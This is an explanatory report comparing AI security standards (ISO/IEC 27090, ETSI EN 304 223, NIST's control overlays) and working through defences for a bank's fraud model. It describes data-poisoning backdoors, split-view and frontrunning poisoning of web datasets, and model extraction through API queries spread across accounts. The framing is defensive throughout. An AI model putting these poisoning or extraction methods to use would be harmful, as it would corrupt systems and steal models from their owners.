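This may be partly because the paper classifies concerns in two slightly different ways. Its formula rates a concern with a likely failure and a moderate impact as high, while its risk matrix rates the same combination as medium. If five of the NIST concerns were of this type, the formula would give 54 and the published 69.23%. The paper does not say whether this happened, and the difference in ratings would not explain the 56.41%.

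### What the audit's numbers measure

A larger problem is that the abstract describes 69.23% of identified risks as "unaddressed" by the NIST framework, but the formula only calculates the share of concerns that the researchers rated as serious. It doesn't account for whether the NIST document, or another document it refers to, deals with those concerns. If the researchers had added 78 trivial complaints, that percentage would have fallen by half without any change to the NIST text.

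Two of the other metrics have similar problems. The *root cause vulnerability score* is the share of total risk that comes from one root cause. These shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. The average is 0.25 for both NIST and the British toolkit, which have concerns under all four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has concerns under three. The paper treats the higher figure as a sign that ALTAI's vulnerabilities are concentrated in particular areas, but any document with three causes would get the same result.

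The *attack vector potential index* multiplies each cause's share of the risk by its share of the concerns, then adds up the results. It is highest when most concerns have the same cause. In ALTAI, 19 concerns are under-defined processes, 5 are ambiguous specifications and 4 are data vulnerabilities. If all 28 were equally risky, the index would be

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51,

which is the published value. The paper interprets this as the greatest exposure to attack among the three documents. It mainly reflects how the researchers sorted their concerns, and it reveals very little about the routes open to an attacker.

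The researchers agreed well with one another, scoring 0.88 for the NIST document on Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This shows that they identified concerns consistently, but not that the concerns lead to attacks or that a document with a higher score leaves its users less secure. Testing that would require comparing security incidents among organisations that relied on different documents. Such evidence is commonly lacking in this field. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* reports that hardly any security metric has solid theoretical or empirical support.

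Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their risk ratings are subjective, that their panel of experts was small and that they may have missed some concerns. They also examined each document in isolation. This puts the NIST Framework at a disadvantage, because NIST refers readers to other documents for much of the security advice. A bank that also used the Cybersecurity Framework might already have dealt with some of the 78 concerns.

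It is also unclear which NIST text the numbers apply to. The results table labels the text "AI RMF 1.0 Playbook", and "Ensure system resilience" does not appear in any of the Framework's 72 outcomes. At least some of the concerns may therefore be about the Playbook, which NIST said it planned to update frequently. The audit ended before the Generative AI Profile came out and did not include ISO/IEC 42001, so its percentages are not evidence about either.

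Still, the researchers reasonably criticise the assumption that an organisation makes a system secure by following one of these documents. The wording of Measure 2.7 supports them on this, whatever the correct percentage is. They accept that ALTAI and the British toolkit were designed to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI, and they do not claim that any of the three documents fails at its original purpose.

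For the bank, the researchers' examples of vague wording are probably more useful than their scores. If its own policy uses phrases such as "acceptable limits" or "regular tracking", it can replace each one with a number, a test method and a date.

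## Standards written about attacks on AI: ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework cover AI risk in general, and only a small part of each is about attacks. Two newer standards are entirely about protecting AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090 explains individual attacks and what to do about them, but it is only guidance. ETSI EN 304 223 contains requirements that a developer can claim to meet, though it explains much less about each attack. Neither specifies how resistant to attack a system must be.

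### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

ISO published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems (ISO, 2026). It covers only security threats and compromises specific to AI. Work on it began in 2022, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page on a website about the ISO information security standards.

The standard covers at least a dozen threats, compared with the three examples in ISO/IEC 42001. It spends about a page on each, describing the threat, the possible consequences of an attack, and how to detect and mitigate it. The threats include data poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection. They also include *model poisoning*, where the attacker tampers with a model instead of its training data, and *output injection*, which usually means that a model's output carries harmful commands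 into another program.

Clause 5 covers applying ordinary information security, clause 6 contains the entries on threats, and clause 7 covers mitigations, including how they interact with threats and with one another. For example, if the bank logs every query to its fraud model to catch someone copying it, the log becomes another store of customers' payment data that a thief might want.

The standard has three annexes. Annex A maps attacks to the assets they threaten and to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. Annex B describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

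Annex A should be especially useful for model theft, which can happen in several places. An early version of OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide to threats and controls, similarly distinguishes between stealing a model's parameters from a live system and stealing them from where engineers work, such as a data scientist's version management system.

OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090. OWASP's AI Exchange is free, while ISO charges for its standard, so many people will probably read the Exchange instead. But the published standard may differ from what OWASP contributed to the draft, so a supplier that follows the Exchange has not necessarily followed the standard.

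### Guidance without a certificate

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, although its English title no longer includes that word. The title of a draft from ISO (2025) began with "Guidance for addressing security threats". By June 2026, the English title of ISO's final draft omitted "Guidance for", although the German title still contained "Leitfaden" ("guide"). ISO's summary of the published standard, which IsecT reproduces, still describes it as guidance.

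Certification bodies therefore cannot certify anything against ISO/IEC 27090. If a supplier advertises an "ISO 27090-certified" model, the bank should ask who issued the certificate and what they checked. A supplier's claim that it used the standard in its threat analysis is more believable, and the bank can ask to see that analysis.

The guidance can still become binding indirectly. If the bank has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, it can use the threats in ISO/IEC 27090 for its risk assessment and put some of the recommended measures in its treatment plan, which it must then carry out. But the auditor could not object merely because the bank ignored the standard's other advice.

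A contract can have the same effect, but it should name the measures the supplier must take. A clause such as "The supplier shall follow ISO/IEC 27090" would be hard to enforce because the supplier could argue about which of the standard's suggestions were suitable.

### What critics find missing

IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. The standard largely disregards accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power failures, and threats from insiders at the organisations that develop or use the AI. It also doesn't consider how AI could help organisations identify and respond to security incidents. In *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post about the final draft, IsecT adds that the standard gives too little weight to harm beyond the organisation that owns the system.

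Leaving out accidents is defensible. A bug can damage the fraud model as badly as an attacker can, but the bank can look for bugs with ordinary software testing. It shouldn't, however, treat its work on ISO/IEC 27090 as a complete risk assessment. The published version's scope refers to "threats and compromises", which describes the content better than the 2025 draft's "security threats and failures".

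The gap on insiders is more serious. An employee with access to the weights file can copy it without bypassing any access control, and someone at a data broker can alter records before the bank receives them. Many measures against outsiders would also slow an insider down, but the bank would need others, such as alerts for unusual downloads and a second person's approval for changes to training data.

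The standard's silence on AI-enabled defence is a limit rather than a defect, because the standard is about securing AI.

IsecT also questions the emphasis on detection, which could suggest that controls work only against detected attacks. Some controls work without detection. Encryption protects the weights in a stolen backup even if the bank never learns of the theft, as long as the thief doesn't also have the key.

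### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI EN 304 223 started as a UK government project. From May to August 2024, the government consulted on a voluntary code of practice for AI security, which it planned to follow with an ETSI standard. 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures don't show whether following the principles makes systems harder to attack.

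The code came out on 31 January 2025. In *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the UK government said it would submit the code and an implementation guide to ETSI as the basis for two documents. ETSI (2025) announced the first, the technical specification TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025. The second, the guide TR 104 128, followed in May.

ETSI then turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted version 2.1.1 on 8 December 2025 and published it the same month. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Much of the text repeats the British code word for word.

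ETSI EN 304 223 covers AI systems in general, including those with deep neural networks, but is not meant for academics who build systems only for research. It has no special status under EU law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it lists no directive or regulation that it supports. A separate European standard for high-risk AI, *prEN 18282*, is in preparation.

Several other ETSI documents accompany EN 304 223:

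- TR 104 128, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives examples of how to meet each provision. It quotes the April 2025 specification, which differs from the European standard in a few places.
- TS 104 216 is about assessing whether a system conforms. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from a British technology trade association, described it in January 2026 as still in development.
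- TR 104 159 will apply the principles to generative AI. ETSI says it will be more prescriptive where necessary.
- TS 104 033, ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), deals with the platforms that AI systems run on.

EN 304 223 cites the guide and TS 104 216 only as informative references, so a supplier can claim conformity without using either.

### Who has to do what

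ETSI divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups. One organisation can belong to more than one of them.

| Role | Definition | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Create or adapt an AI model or system | The bank for its fraud model; the supplier for the monitoring tool |
| System Operators | Deploy or maintain the system | The bank for both |
| Data Custodians | Control permissions for the data and its integrity | The bank's data team, and probably the data broker |
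| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | Staff who review fraud scores |
| Affected entities | People and technologies that the system may concern without their using it | Probably cardholders whose payments the bank blocks |

The last definition is hard to apply because the standard describes affected entities as "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on them. The wording looks like a drafting error.

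Assigning roles makes it harder for a supplier and a customer each to assume that the other is dealing with a problem. For example, a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve has to inform the operator, who has to inform the end-users (5.1.3-2). Resellers may fall outside the system. The UK government notes that its code is unlikely to cover organisations that sell models without developing or deploying them, so a bank that buys through a reseller should ask for evidence from the developer.

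ETSI EN 304 223 has 13 principles in five phases. The principles have 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design, threats, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
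| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

All six provisions on the supply chain use "shall", compared with two of the six on testing. Developers must test a system before releasing it, and operators must test it before deploying it, but independent testers are only recommended. The monitoring requirements are weaker still. An operator must log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1), but analysing the logs for anomalies and security breaches is a "should" (5.4.2-2), so a bank could conform even if it read its logs only after an incident.

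### Data poisoning and model theft compared

ISO/IEC 27090 has entries on poisoning and on model stealing, each with advice on detecting and mitigating the attack. EN 304 223 spreads the relevant measures across several principles, and the table lists the main ones. An API is an interface that lets other programs use the model.

| Attack | Provision | What the organisation does | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
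| Data poisoning | 5.1.3-1 | Analyses threats and manages risks, with poisoning as one of the threats | "Shall" for the analysis, "should" for including poisoning |
| Data poisoning | 5.2.1-4.1 | Checks and cleans data and inputs, and repeats this when it revises the model in response to feedback or continuous learning | "Shall" |
| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2 | Documents where public training data came from and how it uses the data | "Shall" |
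| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2.1 | Records at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection | "Should" |
| Data poisoning | 5.4.2-2 | Analyses logs for unexpected behaviour | "Should" |
| Both | 5.2.2-2 | Protects an API that it offers to outsiders, for example by limiting the rate of queries | "Shall" |
| Model theft | 5.2.1-4.2 | Puts "proportionate protections" in place for weights that could be confidential | "Shall" |
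| Model theft | 5.2.2-1 | Evaluates its access controls and identifies measures to secure models, data and APIs | "Shall" |
| Model theft | 5.2.5-4 | Checks whether the model's outputs let users reverse engineer it | "Should" |

EN 304 223 is stricter about poisoning than ISO/IEC 42001 because organisations must check their data to conform to it. ETSI also defines "sanitisation" as removing malicious content as well as errors, so a developer that looks only for empty fields would have trouble showing that it conforms. The standard does not specify which checks to use or how many false records they should catch.

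ETSI acknowledges that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and wants them to be able to check later whether a reported attack affected their data. But the documentation requirement applies only to data from public sources, so a bank that buys payment records from a broker would have to rely on other provisions, such as the one on assessing external components (5.1.2-4). The standard does not state whether a dataset is a "component", though ETSI's guide treats datasets as components.

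ETSI separates the two methods of model theft fairly well, although it does not use the words "model theft" or "extraction". Its provision on confidential weights covers weight theft, and its provision on APIs covers extraction. However, the API provision applies only if the developer offers an API to "external customers or collaborators". It would apply if the bank sold fraud scores to smaller banks, but not if the bank used its fraud model only in-house, even though outsiders could still learn about the model by observing which payments are approved or declined.

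Retired models are another possible gap. An organisation that decommissions a model has to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2), which doesn't explicitly mention the model's weights. The principle's heading refers to disposing of models as well as data, so the requirement presumably covers weights, but it would be safer for a developer to list old weights and backups in its own procedure.

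### What a developer would do differently

Suppose the bank is about to train its fraud model on the broker's two million payment records and plans to sell fraud scores to smaller banks through an API.

A bank using ISO/IEC 27090 would start from the attacks. Its security team could use Annex A to find out which attacks threaten training data and which threaten a model in use, then read the entries on poisoning and model stealing. The team would then have an analysis of how each attack might happen at the bank, how staff would notice it, and what they could do. If the bank then decided to do nothing, no auditor could fault it under ISO/IEC 27090.

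With EN 304 223, the bank would start from a list of duties. It would need an inventory of its data and models, an assessment of the broker, checks on the purchased records, a development environment separate from normal operations, controls on the API and a security test before release. It would also have to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and prepare incident and recovery plans. An assessor could ask for evidence of every item. But the standard itself contains little guidance on how to recognise a poisoned payment record.

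The two documents work better together, because EN 304 223 can require the bank to have checks and ISO/IEC 27090 can help it choose which ones.

ETSI's guide shows how the provisions apply to four kinds of project, including a software company that adapts a publicly available model to detect fraudulent transactions. The company removes malicious entries from its training data, records where the data came from, and keeps a clean dataset and an earlier version of the model in case of poisoning. For commercial datasets, it also records the supplier's contact details and a link to the documentation, which would help when the data comes from a broker.

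The company guards against model theft by setting alerts for access to the weights, limiting the rate of API queries and watching for unusual numbers of queries about high-risk transactions. It also considers showing the smaller banks a risk category of "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a score such as 0.8731, so that each query would reveal less about the model. A determined customer could still make a rough copy, and honest customers would have less information to work with.

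The guide also partly addresses insider threats by recommending limits on operators' access to input variables, so that a compromised insider cannot tamper with the model's predictions.

These are examples, and ETSI accepts other solutions. In one example, a 20% spike in fraud signals triggers an investigation. If "fraud signals" means the model's own alerts, a backdoor that lets stolen cards through would reduce those alerts, so the bank would also need to watch for fraud that customers report later.

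### No pass mark

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current system could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because no known defence stops every attack. ETSI cannot intend that reading, since it also recognises that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls (5.1.3-4). The standard gives no figure for how much resistance is enough.

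Suppose two companies each sell a fraud-detection model. Testers make 1,000 attempts to get a stolen card past each model, using the same methods. They succeed 30 times against the first and 450 times against the second, so the attack success rates are 3% and 45%.

Both companies analysed the threats, cleaned their data and tested their models before release, so both have met the testing requirement (5.2.5-1), which is that a test took place as part of a security assessment. An assessor could argue that the second model does not "withstand" attacks. The company could reply that some risk always remains, and that operators may consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls (5.1.3-1.3). The assessor would have no threshold for deciding between these arguments.

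Other terms are just as flexible. In the companion guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. The guide suggests limiting queries to a language model to "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the provider to choose X. ETSI also excludes from the guide's scope how to verify conformity to each provision.

Retraining raises a similar problem. The bank has to repeat its data checks when continuous learning changes the model, but the standard only recommends a new security test after a "major" update (5.4.1-2). One could argue that every retrained model is a new release and needs a test anyway, though a bank that retrains monthly and tests annually could argue that it doesn't.

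ISO/IEC 27090 has no formal pass mark either, because a system cannot be claimed to conform to it. The bank could still use the standard's descriptions of attacks to design a test and set its own limit for passing.

### Is the general wording justified?

The main argument for general wording is that a general duty to manage risks, as in ISO/IEC 42001, also covers attacks that appear after the standard is drafted. IsecT, though critical of the narrow scope of ISO/IEC 27090, concedes that AI risks and controls change daily while an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years.

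Another reason is the variety of projects, which in ETSI's guide range from a council's planning chatbot to a large language model that a company sells access to. A limit on queries makes sense for that company, but the guide marks it as "not applicable" to a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.

A fixed pass mark could also mislead customers. If a standard required that no more than 5% of a published set of attacks succeed, developers could train their models to resist that set and remain vulnerable to slightly different attacks. Customers might then trust the result more than they trust today's vague claims, even though they would have less reason to.

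The argument against general wording is that customers cannot use conformity to compare products. The companies with 3% and 45% success rates could both claim conformity, although the better one would have spent more money. Over time, this rewards suppliers for finding the cheapest acceptable reading of each provision. Two assessors could also examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a product conforms.

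The speed argument is weaker for older attacks, too. Spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter about ten years before ISO/IEC 27090 came out, and researchers have since developed many ways of testing for evasion. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) has entries for several of them, including some for testers with full knowledge of the model. ETSI could require developers to try some of these methods, or equally strong ones, and update the list of methods separately from the main standard.

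The argument for general wording is a good reason not to set a universal pass mark, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to report results. A standard could require every developer to state which attacks it tried, how many attempts it allowed, how often they succeeded, and the test date and model version. This rule would not go out of date when a new attack appeared, and the bank could decide for itself whether 3% or 45% was acceptable. Provision 5.2.5-3 of EN 304 223, on sharing test findings with operators, comes close, but it uses "should" and does not specify what the findings must include.

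ETSI seems to be moving towards general principles supported by more specific documents, such as the planned report on generative AI and TS 104 008, a method for continuous, automated assessment. ETSI (2026) introduced TS 104 008 because one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. More frequent assessment would help with the bank's monthly retraining, but someone would still have to decide what to measure and which results should cause concern.

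## Choosing controls against data poisoning and model theft

ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI EN 304 223 leave organisations to decide which safeguards to use against an attack. NIST's planned control overlays should make the choice easier, because each will explain how to apply controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of AI system.

NIST (2025) announced the project in August 2025 as COSAiS, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026 because of the order that replaced "AI" with "SI", according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The overlays are still about protecting AI systems. The best guide to how they will work is an annotated outline from January 2026, in which NIST (2026) drafted sample entries for predictive AI, such as the bank's fraud model.

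### From an attack to a control

SP 800-53 groups its controls into families with two-letter codes. In AC-06, "AC" stands for access control, and the control is "least privilege", which means giving people and programs only the access they need. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, an addition to a basic control. For example, SC-07 covers protecting a system's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop data from leaking out.

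NIST develops an overlay in three steps:

1. Take the attacks and countermeasures in the 2025 taxonomy and match them with controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation probably has already.
3. Tailor the controls to a particular use of AI.

For the second step, NIST assumes that the AI system has a "moderate" impact rating, meaning that a security failure could do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm. It also assumes that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, a ready-made set of controls for such systems. The overlay can still include controls from the baseline if they need extra explanation for AI.

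The outline's two use cases are a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applications. The fraud model resembles the screening system because outsiders supply the inputs to both. Like both use cases, the fraud model keeps learning from results, because the bank retrains it on recent payments.

The entry on vulnerability scanning (RA-05) is an example of tailoring. SP 800-53 lets the organisation decide how often to scan. NIST proposes scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's risk assessment. A *pipeline* is the chain of programs that collects data, prepares it and trains the model. The bank would still have to decide whether its monthly retraining counts as a significant change.

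Tailoring can alter a control's requirement, its parameters (such as the frequency of scans) or the discussion that explains it. In the 11 sample entries, NIST leaves every requirement unchanged and sets a parameter only for RA-05. The rest of the advice on AI is in the discussions. An assessor who checked only the requirements would therefore use the same text as for any other computer system.

### Six controls outside the baseline

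Five of the 11 sample controls belong to the moderate baseline: least privilege (AC-06), baseline configuration (CM-02), impact analyses (CM-04), vulnerability scanning (RA-05) and automated monitoring (SI-04(02)). The other six do not. The table summarises how NIST would apply them to predictive AI.

| Control | Use for predictive AI | Linked attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | Developers keep track of threats to the model, datasets and tools | Data poisoning, evasion, attacks through suppliers |
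| SA-15(01), quality metrics | The organisation sets measures of quality, which can include resistance to known attacks, and holds back models that miss them | Evasion |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat and vulnerability information | Developers apply lessons from existing AI systems to new ones | Evasion |
| SC-05(03), detection and monitoring of denial-of-service attacks | Staff watch for uncontrolled queries, corrupting data and unusual activity | Model extraction |
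| SC-07(10), prevention of exfiltration | The organisation stops information about the model and its training data from leaking, including through normal use | Model extraction, membership inference, reconstruction of data |
| SI-03(08), detection of unauthorised commands | Software checks incoming data for hidden commands | Model poisoning |

An organisation can therefore comply fully with the moderate baseline without doing any of these six things. If a supplier cites that baseline as proof that nobody can copy its model through queries, the customer should ask about SC-07(10).

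But six out of 11 does not measure how far ordinary compliance falls short, because NIST chose the 11 controls as illustrations and lists 48 more candidates, from penetration testing to automatic voltage controls. A company may also have adopted some of the six already, since they come from the general catalogue and are not unique to AI.

A control's place in the baseline also doesn't mean that the AI system is covered. The bank might have least privilege (AC-06) in place on paper, and apply it carefully to employees, while all its training programs share one powerful account. A private bank may never have used SP 800-53, in which case the six extra controls are the wrong place to start. NIST plans to revisit the assumption about the moderate baseline based on feedback.

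The links between attacks and controls are also imprecise. The entry on automated monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion, but its only attack identifier is the one for model extraction. The identifier for backdoors, NISTAML.023, is missing from all 11 entries, although several controls against other kinds of poisoning would also help against a backdoor.

Weight theft is a bigger problem for this method because the taxonomy omits it. But NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays should cover, and the candidate controls include one for protecting stored information (SC-28).

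### Which overlays exist

NIST plans a series of five reports.

| Report | Subject | Relevance to the bank | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | Background for all its systems | Notes in the January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Fraud model | The outline, with 11 sample entries |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Email assistant | A description in the 2025 concept paper |
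| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Any model that the bank builds | A description in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups | Any assistant that takes actions | A description in the concept paper |

None of the five seems to have come out by mid-November 2026, even as a draft. NIST had hoped to release the first public draft early in its 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January, it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to between April and June 2026. It expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

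A supplier that claims to follow "the COSAiS overlay" can therefore only mean the outline, which NIST describes as incomplete. According to Mondaq, SP 800-53 is mandatory for contractors under US federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Agencies could make the finished overlays mandatory in the same way by writing them into contracts.

### Data poisoning

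Until the overlays are published, the bank has to combine the outline with other advice. For poisoning, the most useful addition is *AI Data Security* (2025), voluntary guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI. The US National Security Agency wrote it with two other American agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

In the earlier example, a criminal inserted 300 of the broker's two million payment records to create a backdoor. The bank has several chances to catch these records or limit the damage.

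#### Provenance records

NSA recommends logging the path that data takes through an AI system in a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter, so that no single person can change the data unnoticed. If the bank finds a false record, it can use the ledger to find everything else that came from the same source. The matching control in SP 800-53 is SR-04, one of NIST's 48 candidates.

A ledger does not show whether a record is true. If a criminal uses a stolen card and the cardholder never notices, the transaction is wrongly labeled "honest", even though its record comes from a real card issuer and has a flawless history.

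NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data contains no *known* compromised material. A broker that has not noticed tampering can sign this certification in good faith, so the bank should also ask how the broker looks for false records.

#### Access rights for training pipelines

Under AC-06, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline, prediction service and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to specific datasets, model files and computers. The program that trains the fraud model could then read payment records but not change them. Someone who broke into the service that scores payments could not reach the training data from there.

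These limits apply only inside the bank. The bank does not set permissions at the broker, where the criminal changed the records. The limits also do little against an employee whose job is to add training data, or against criminals who add records by making payments.

#### Integrity checks

To check that nobody has altered a file, the bank can calculate its *hash*, a short code that changes if even one character in the file changes. Let *H* be the hash function, *D* the dataset that the broker sent and *D′* the dataset on the bank's server. If

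H(D′) ≠ H(D),

something has changed on the way or in storage. NSA recommends signing a dataset when it arrives, having people sign any later changes they make, and verifying the database's certificate before each training run. If the certificate check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database.

Hashes are especially useful for datasets from the web, which matter more for the language model behind the bank's email assistant than for its fraud model. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than the material itself. When the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put something else there. This is called *split-view poisoning*. NSA cites research that estimates the cost of gaining enough control over many such datasets at about $1,000, and in one case at $60. If the people who compile the list publish a hash for every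 item, anyone downloading the dataset can discard the items that have changed.

*Frontrunning poisoning* gets around this check. Wikipedia publishes copies of its content at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The official copy then includes the false text, and its hash is correct. According to the research that NSA cites, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Publishers can make this harder by copying pages in random order, or by freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

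The broker's data has the same weakness. If the criminal inserted the 300 records before the broker calculated the hash, a successful check proves only that the bank received the false records intact.

#### Screening

Screening means looking for suspicious records in the data itself. NSA recommends anomaly detection to find and remove them, and cleaning the data before every training run. NIST lists two SP 800-53 controls as candidates, one for validating inputs (SI-10) and one for accepting them only from trusted sources in approved formats (SI-10(05)).

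False alarms are a practical difficulty because poisoned records can be so rare. Suppose the bank's screening flags 80% of the false records and only 1% of the honest ones. It would flag

0.80 × 300 = 240 false records and 0.01 × 1,999,700 ≈ 19,997 honest ones.

Only about 1.2% of the flagged records would be false. The bank could pay analysts to go through more than 20,000 records, or it could delete them all. Deletion would remove many unusual but honest payments, and the model might then treat customers with unusual habits more harshly. In either case, 60 false records would stay in the dataset. (These rates are invented, and a careful criminal would try to make the false records look normal.)

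The NSA considers it impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods for the largest models and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". It asks developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

NSA also suggests adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are only a few of them. This advice now looks doubtful, because a study published later in 2025 by Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data did little to protect language models. It may still help a fraud model, though the bank should test this before relying on it.

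#### Comparison with a trusted model

The bank can keep a model that it trained without the broker's data and run it next to the new one. Let *f* be the new model, *g* the trusted one and *x* a payment. An analyst looks at every payment for which

|f(x) − g(x)| > d,

where *d* is the largest difference in fraud score that the bank is willing to ignore. Doing this with live payments has an advantage over a test before release. The bank does not know that the backdoor responds to amounts ending in 37 cents, but when the criminals start using it, their payments may show up among the disagreements.

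The method depends on the quality of the trusted model, *g*. If *g* learned from data with the same false records, the two models will agree on the payments the method is meant to catch. As customers' habits change, *g* will also become outdated. The models will then disagree more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and the bank will have to replace *g* with a newer model that it trusts less.

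NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change in a model's behaviour is probably drift, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible place to start, but a criminal can add false records slowly enough for the change to look like drift, and a backdoor that affects only a few payments a day may cause no visible change.

NSA also suggests combining several different models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them. For the bank, this works only if the models learn from different data, because five models trained on the broker's records would probably all have the backdoor.

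#### Rollback

If the bank discovers the backdoor, it can return to an earlier version of the model. It needs to restore the earlier data too, because retraining on the current data next month would bring the backdoor back. NSA recommends storing each lasting change to a record as a new entry and documenting the change, which would let the bank rebuild the dataset as it was on any date. The bank would also need to restore the settings of the model and its data pipeline, which NIST wants organisations to include under baseline configuration (CM-02).

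It is hard to choose which date to roll back to. If the bank bought the data in March and discovered the fraud in September, its archive may contain six poisoned versions, all of which passed their tests. Going back to February also loses what the model has since learned from legitimate data about new kinds of fraud, and it doesn't recover the stolen money.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update its guide to handling security incidents and to provide related guidance on incidents that involve training data and models. NIST may also extend its advice on logs to cover provenance and forensic evidence.

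For the fraud model, screening and the trusted model are probably the most valuable additions to ordinary security, because the false records arrive through permitted routes. Access rights and hashes are cheaper, and the bank should have them anyway, but they would not have stopped this criminal.

### Model extraction

Once the bank sells fraud scores through its API, any of the smaller banks, or a thief who gets hold of a customer's account, could use the scores to train a copy of the model.

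Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July 2026, list this threat among those that AI data centres face and recommend controlling it at the *AI gateway*, where outside requests arrive before they reach the model. A gateway can limit the rate of requests, track how much each user consumes, and record requests and answers.

#### Query limits

A limit on queries has to leave enough room for the busiest honest customer. Suppose a smaller bank normally checks 50,000 payments a day, but 120,000 on the busiest shopping day of the year. If the limit is 60,000, half its payments on that day go without a score. If the limit is 120,000, someone who wants to copy the model can collect

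30 × 120,000 = 3.6 million

scored payments in a month. The bank could set a lower limit for ordinary days and raise it when a customer gives notice of a peak. This would slow a copier, but it creates extra work for honest customers, and an unexpected rush would still cause trouble.

Several accounts can also split the queries needed to copy a model, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. A provider that limits queries per account therefore also needs to check who is behind the accounts. This is much easier for a bank with 20 business customers than for a company that sells chatbot access to anyone with a credit card.

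#### Monitoring

Guo and Tomlinson note that the attacker may send legitimate queries. They consider logging queries and the model's responses a key first step, so that staff can look for suspicious activity. They also regard AI-powered tools as essential, such as one that evaluates a prompt before the main model receives it. The bank would have to secure this tool too.

NIST links three of the 11 controls in its overlay outline to model extraction: SI-04(02), SC-05(03) and SC-07(10). All three involve watching for unusual activity or leaks. Under SC-07(10), NIST also suggests testing for ways an attacker could feed data into a model to extract more information. How often to test depends on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

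One warning sign that someone is copying a fraud-scoring model would be thousands of payments that differ only in the amount. But an honest customer may send a similar series to test its API connection. If the bank blocks the account automatically, real shoppers could be left waiting at the till. If it only raises an alert, the copier may finish before anyone reads it. A copier who submits real payments in a natural order may not trigger an alert.

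The bank should also guard the logs as carefully as the payment records, because NSA advises treating an AI system's output as just as sensitive as its input.

#### Less detailed output

The bank could also give customers risk categories instead of exact scores, as in the example from ETSI's guide. A score with four decimal places can take about 10,000 values, so it contains at most

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

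If the bank returns only "low", "medium" or "high", the answer contains at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits,

or about an eighth as much. This doesn't mean that a copier needs exactly eight times as many queries, since much depends on the model and on which payments the copier chooses.

Losing the exact scores matters most to honest customers who set their own thresholds. One small bank may want to block every payment scoring above 0.80, while another blocks only those above 0.95 because its customers complain about refusals. If both receive "high" for everything above 0.80, the second bank has to refuse more honest payments or check them by hand. The bank providing the scores could give exact ones only to customers whose identity and payment volumes it has verified, although one of those customers might be the one copying the model.

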